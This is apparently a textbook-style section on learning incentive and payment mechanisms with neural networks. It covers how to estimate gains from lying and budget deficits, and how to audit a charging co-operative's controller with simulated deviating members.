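Where no theorem guarantees both approximate truthfulness and long-run budget balance, an operator can train a neural network to set payments and then test it. A network can handle taxes, traffic and other settings that are too complicated for the formulas in earlier sections. But the operator usually can't tell by inspecting the network how much agents could gain by lying or how much money the mechanism might lose.

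### Learning from simulated agents

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, train a controller on simulated agents that learn by trial and error:

1. The agents act under the current incentive rule.
2. Each agent adjusts its behaviour slightly to earn more under that rule.
3. The agents act again, and the controller's score is their total welfare minus the cost of its payments.
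4. The controller calculates how a slightly different rule would have changed the agents' adjustments, and through them its score. It then changes the rule in the direction that raises the score.

Suppose Ana draws 7 units of energy at a price of 1 euro per unit. Her best choice at that price is 6, and each adjustment takes her halfway there, so she moves to 6.5. At a price of 2 euros, she would have moved to 6. Since the co-operative wants her to draw 4, it raises the price. Predicting her moves requires a model of how she learns. Yang and colleagues give the controller access to the agents' internal parameters, and suggest replacing these with a model that imitates observed behaviour where necessary.

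One test of the method used a game called Escape Room. In one version, an agent earns 10 by leaving the room, but only if two of the five agents each give up 1 to pull a lever. The trained controller pays two agents slightly more than 1 each to pull it, and its score approaches the maximum of 26. A controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, because its payments changed the agents' behaviour only in later episodes, after it had received its score.

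The payments in Escape Room come from outside, and the controller has no budget limit. Subtracting the cost of the payments from the score only discourages the controller from spending a euro that brings less than a euro of benefit.

Yang and colleagues argue that incentive compatibility does not generally apply to such simulations, because the payoffs may be public, an agent's preferences change whenever the controller changes its rewards, and the aim is to study how behaviour develops rather than to find an equilibrium. These reasons don't apply to the charging co-operative, where Ana's value for an hour is private and doesn't depend on the price. The simulated agents never consider how their behaviour trains the controller, so they resemble the myopic agents in earlier sections.

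In a simulated economy, the same method found tax rates that produced a better combination of output and equality than US federal rates. But in one run that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the score peaked early because high taxes on skilled agents made incomes nearly equal. A short test ending at that peak would have missed that the agents then worked less and output collapsed before the controller found better rates.

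### Newer controllers and recommender mechanisms

Later work often replaces simulated learning with a prediction of where behaviour will settle. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains a controller using a second network that predicts an approximate equilibrium. One controller can then handle games with two to sixteen actions per player. In two of the paper's three test problems, the controller receives the players' payoffs as input, so players have nothing to misreport. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei and Han, 2026) includes the cost of side payments in the objective and proves that its algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help but which may not be the best solution.

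*Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) considers agents with private information. Each agent reports its type once, and the mechanism recommends a complete plan of action to it. An agent could misreport its type and then ignore the recommended plan, so the paper measures the gain from the best combination of lying and disobeying.

The neural-network mechanism was tested on two repeated games, a lane-changing game, and two congestion games. Agents' gains from deviating were calculated exactly in the repeated games. In the larger games, they were measured by training agents to deviate. Incentives to misreport and disobey were generally weaker than under standard multi-agent learning, and several times weaker in one game, while total welfare was competitive. But the gains from deviating are averaged over agents' types, which can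 hide a large gain for a rare type.

The mechanism also encourages participation by recommending that, if an agent opts out, the others follow plans that leave that agent as badly off as possible. A low measured gain from leaving may therefore reflect this threat rather than a benefit from taking part, and the others may not want to carry it out.

### Three kinds of assurance

An operator can build a property into the payment formula, penalise violations during training, or measure violations afterwards.

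| Assurance | Truthfulness | Budget balance |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the formula | The network only chooses the settings of a truthful rule | The operator pays out exactly what it collects |
| Encouraged by a penalty | Training reduces the gains from lying that a search finds | Training reduces deficits on simulated data |
| Measured afterwards | Test agents look for profitable lies | Testers track the account over complete runs |

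*Affine maximizer auctions* are perfectly truthful by design. They generalise VCG by giving each bidder a weight and each outcome a fixed bonus, both of which a network can choose. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022) note in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* that such auctions may exclude the mechanism that earns the most. RegretNet, an earlier network that sets allocations and payments more freely, can approximate any mechanism but is only approximately truthful.

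Learning can break a condition of the built-in guarantee. *DiffAuction* (2026), which designs auctions for advertising in generated images, proves truthfulness assuming that the weights and bonuses don't depend on the current reports. If the co-operative retrained them each week on past reports, members could lie to get better weights later, as they could with the learned minimum price.

*Neural Double Auction Mechanism* (Suehara, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) studies markets with several buyers and sellers. The mechanism secures participation by design, because a buyer never pays more than its bid and a seller never receives less than its ask. Training discourages deficits and gains from lying through penalties that increase while violations persist. The table shows results for two buyers and two sellers, with values between 0 and 1 euro. McAfee's auction is an older rule that is truthful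 and never runs a deficit.

| Mechanism | Average gain from trade (euros) | Average deficit (euros) | Average gain from lying (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee's auction | 0.376 | 0 | 0 |
| VCG | 0.437 | 0.220 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0.413 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |

If the network ran every hour for a year, its deficits would add up to about 18 cents, compared with about 1,900 euros under VCG. A participant who knew everyone else's reports could gain about 44 euros over the year by telling the lies the search found. The penalty applies only to deficits, so it doesn't prevent a surplus from building up.

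### How balancing payments can change incentives

The tax rule that Yang and colleagues use balances the budget whatever the agents do, because it shares all revenue equally among them. By contrast, the constants in Zhang and colleagues' payments cancel exactly only if agents respond as the planner predicts.

Sharing revenue also lowers the effective tax rate. With ten agents, each gets back a tenth of its own payment, so a 40% tax on extra income becomes a 36% tax. The controller can account for this if the simulation includes the refunds, but not if the operator adds them after training.

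Rescaling payments so that they sum to zero can do much more damage. In the resale example, VCG charges Ben the value s that Ana reports and pays Ana the value b that Ben reports. To remove the deficit, suppose the co-operative multiplies Ana's payment by s/b. She then receives

b × s/b = s,

which is simply her own report. The budget balances for every pair of reports, but honesty now earns her nothing. If she reports r, she expects to gain (r − s)(1 − r), so her best report is (1 + s)/2. If the hour is worth 30 cents to her, she asks for 65 and gains about 12 cents on average. The average gain from trade falls from 16.7 cents to 12.5, no better than a fixed price of 50 cents.

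Splitting the deficit equally would also lead both traders to misreport, as in the midpoint trading described earlier. An operator who changes payments to balance the budget therefore has to test truthfulness again.

Some learned payments don't balance. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), agents reward and penalise one another according to differences in their earnings. If three agents normally earn 0 and one of them earns 1, that agent loses 1 and each of the others gains 1. If these payments were made in real money, the extra 1 would have to come from outside.

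### Estimating epsilon from samples

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, show how to estimate ε for the average form of truthfulness defined earlier. For Ana, the method works as follows:

1. Collect N samples of the other members' true values.
2. Choose a grid of possible values and reports for Ana.
3. For every combination of a true value and a false report on the grid, calculate her average gain from lying over the samples.
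4. Take the largest average as the estimate.

A coarse grid can miss the most profitable lie. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, rescaled to euros, a bidder values an item at 1 euro and pays her own bid if she wins. The grid contains bids of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 cents. If the sampled rival bids are 20, 40, 60 and 80 cents, she can gain almost 30 cents on average, but the best bid on the grid gains her only 25 cents. If all four rival bids are between 77 and 85 cents, she can gain almost 15 cents by bidding just above 85, but no bid on the grid gains her anything.

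The error therefore depends on how quickly utility can change between grid points. Suppose utilities lie between −1 and 1 and every possible type is within w of a grid point. Let L be the fastest rate at which utility changes where it has no jumps, and let k be the largest number of samples that produce a jump within w of any one point. With high probability, the true ε exceeds the estimate by at most

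4Lw + 8k/N + 2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√((1/(2N)) ln(2n/δ)).

The terms with w and k account for error from the grid, and the other terms account for sampling error. The number of agents is n, d measures how complicated their utility functions can be, and the bound fails with probability at most 2δ. In a single-item auction where the winner pays their own bid, L is 1 and d is 2.

With three members, values up to 12 euros, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the sampling terms total about 1.88 euros. Reducing them to 22 cents takes a million samples, or 114 years of hourly auctions. If grid points are close enough that w corresponds to 1.2 cents, and at most 60 of the 10,000 samples produce jumps within that distance of any one point, the grid adds at most 62 cents. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual error may be smaller. The samples have to be true values, but the co-operative's records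 contain reports, which may be false.

### Why failing to find a lie proves little

The largest gain that a search finds is, apart from sampling error, only a lower bound on the gain from the best lie, unless the gain between tested reports is also bounded. Suehara and colleagues searched for lies during training by taking 25 small steps in the direction that raised utility. This method can stop at a lie that is better than its neighbours but worse than a more distant one. It can also fail to start, as in the example with rival bids between 77 and 85 cents, where someone who bids 50 cents gains nothing from any small change.

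Even a fine grid may not help much with a neural network. If utility could change 100 times as fast as the report, the term 4Lw alone would be 4.80 euros with the grid above.

Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, measure how far an unknown mechanism is from truthful by ε, the share of its outcomes that would have to change to make it truthful. With n members, n/ε runs are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to distinguish a truthful mechanism from one that is at least ε away from truthful. For ten members and an ε of 1%, that is on the order of 1,000 runs. But finding a single violation can take exponentially many runs. If 30 members can each report only a high or a low value, there are more than a billion combinations of reports. A violation in just one combination would barely affect this ε, however much a member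 could gain from it.

### Testing a live auction

Advertisers can test an auction without seeing its code. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) describes a test bidder that randomly divides each day's auctions into groups. It bids its true value in one group and a different amount in each of the others, then compares the average results. An algorithm chooses the alternative bids that could plausibly be most profitable given the results so far. For a bidder with a known value, the bound on the error is roughly proportional to 1/T after T days, and more auctions per day reduce it further.

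The method assumes that the rules in every auction come from the same unknown distribution. This assumption fails if bids change later rules. Under the learned minimum price described earlier, Ana gains 1 euro an hour by always reporting 6 euros instead of her true value of 8. Suppose she tests this by choosing one of the two reports at random each hour. Her current price depends on her previous report, so she pays an average of 5.50 euros whether she currently reports 6 or 8, and the test measures no gain. To find the gain, she would have to compare long periods in which she always reports 6 with long periods in which she always reports 8.

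Feng and colleagues say that an earlier experiment by Lahaie and others covers cases where an advertiser's bid sets its own later minimum price. A controller that retrains a whole network is harder to test, because one report may affect many payments for a long time. Last month's estimate of ε may also describe a payment rule that no longer exists. Han and colleagues' safety margins deal with this, but only for myopic agents.

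The payments change, but the procedure for updating them is usually fixed. A tester can therefore treat a complete run of the controller as one mechanism and an agent's strategy for that run as one report. This matches the definition of truthfulness over a whole horizon, but it makes a grid search infeasible. If Ana can report any whole number of euros from 0 to 12 each hour, there are more than 10^187 possible sequences of reports for a single week.

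### An audit for the charging co-operative

The co-operative could instead audit its controller by training simulated members to exploit it. Suppose it has a reserve of 5,000 euros and wants no member to gain more by lying than 50 euros a year, which is what Ana's evening is worth to her. It should set both limits before testing.

The auditors would first simulate many years with honest members, with the controller updating as it would in real use. They would then let one member deviate, starting with simple strategies such as always under-reporting by 10% or reporting low values for the first month. Next, they would use reinforcement learning to train a member that counts all hours equally and sees whatever a real member would see. The training has to reward the member's total gain over the year, because a member that tries to maximise its gain each hour will not learn to give something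 up now for better prices later. Other tests should train two or more members together, since they may profit from lies that would not help one member alone.

To measure the gain, the auditors would simulate each of 400 new years twice with the same values for everyone, once with the trained member and once with that member being honest. If the member gains 30 euros on average, with a standard deviation across years of 60 euros, the standard error is 3 euros. This strategy's average gain is then clearly below the limit of 50 euros, but a better strategy might exceed it. If the gain is still rising when training stops, the auditors should train the member for longer.

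Testers can also check whether their search works by adding a known flaw to the controller. If the flaw is the learned minimum price, with the values in the earlier example, a trained member should find a way to save about 1 euro an hour. If it doesn't, its failure to exploit the real controller is only weak evidence that the controller is truthful.

The auditors should record the fund after every payment, because a controller can balance the year's budget and still exhaust the reserve by June. If the fund never falls below −5,000 euros in 400 independent simulated years, the auditors can be 95% confident that the probability of such a fall in any one year is below about 0.75%. Over ten years, the probability could be as high as 7%. These figures apply only if real members and their values resemble the simulated ones.

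The co-operative can guarantee that the fund's deficit never exceeds 5,000 euros by refusing any subsidy or refund that would take it past that limit. Members might then lie to collect money before payments stop, so the auditors have to include the limit when they train the deviating members.

They should also repeat the tests under different conditions, such as a holiday, a broken charger or a doubling of all values. Altmann and colleagues found that an earlier method for learning incentives sustained cooperation with the original payoffs but failed when they multiplied all payoffs by the same factor, which does not change the strategic problem. The audit can cover routine updates to the payments because the simulations include them. If the co-operative changes the update procedure itself, however, it has to train the deviating members again.
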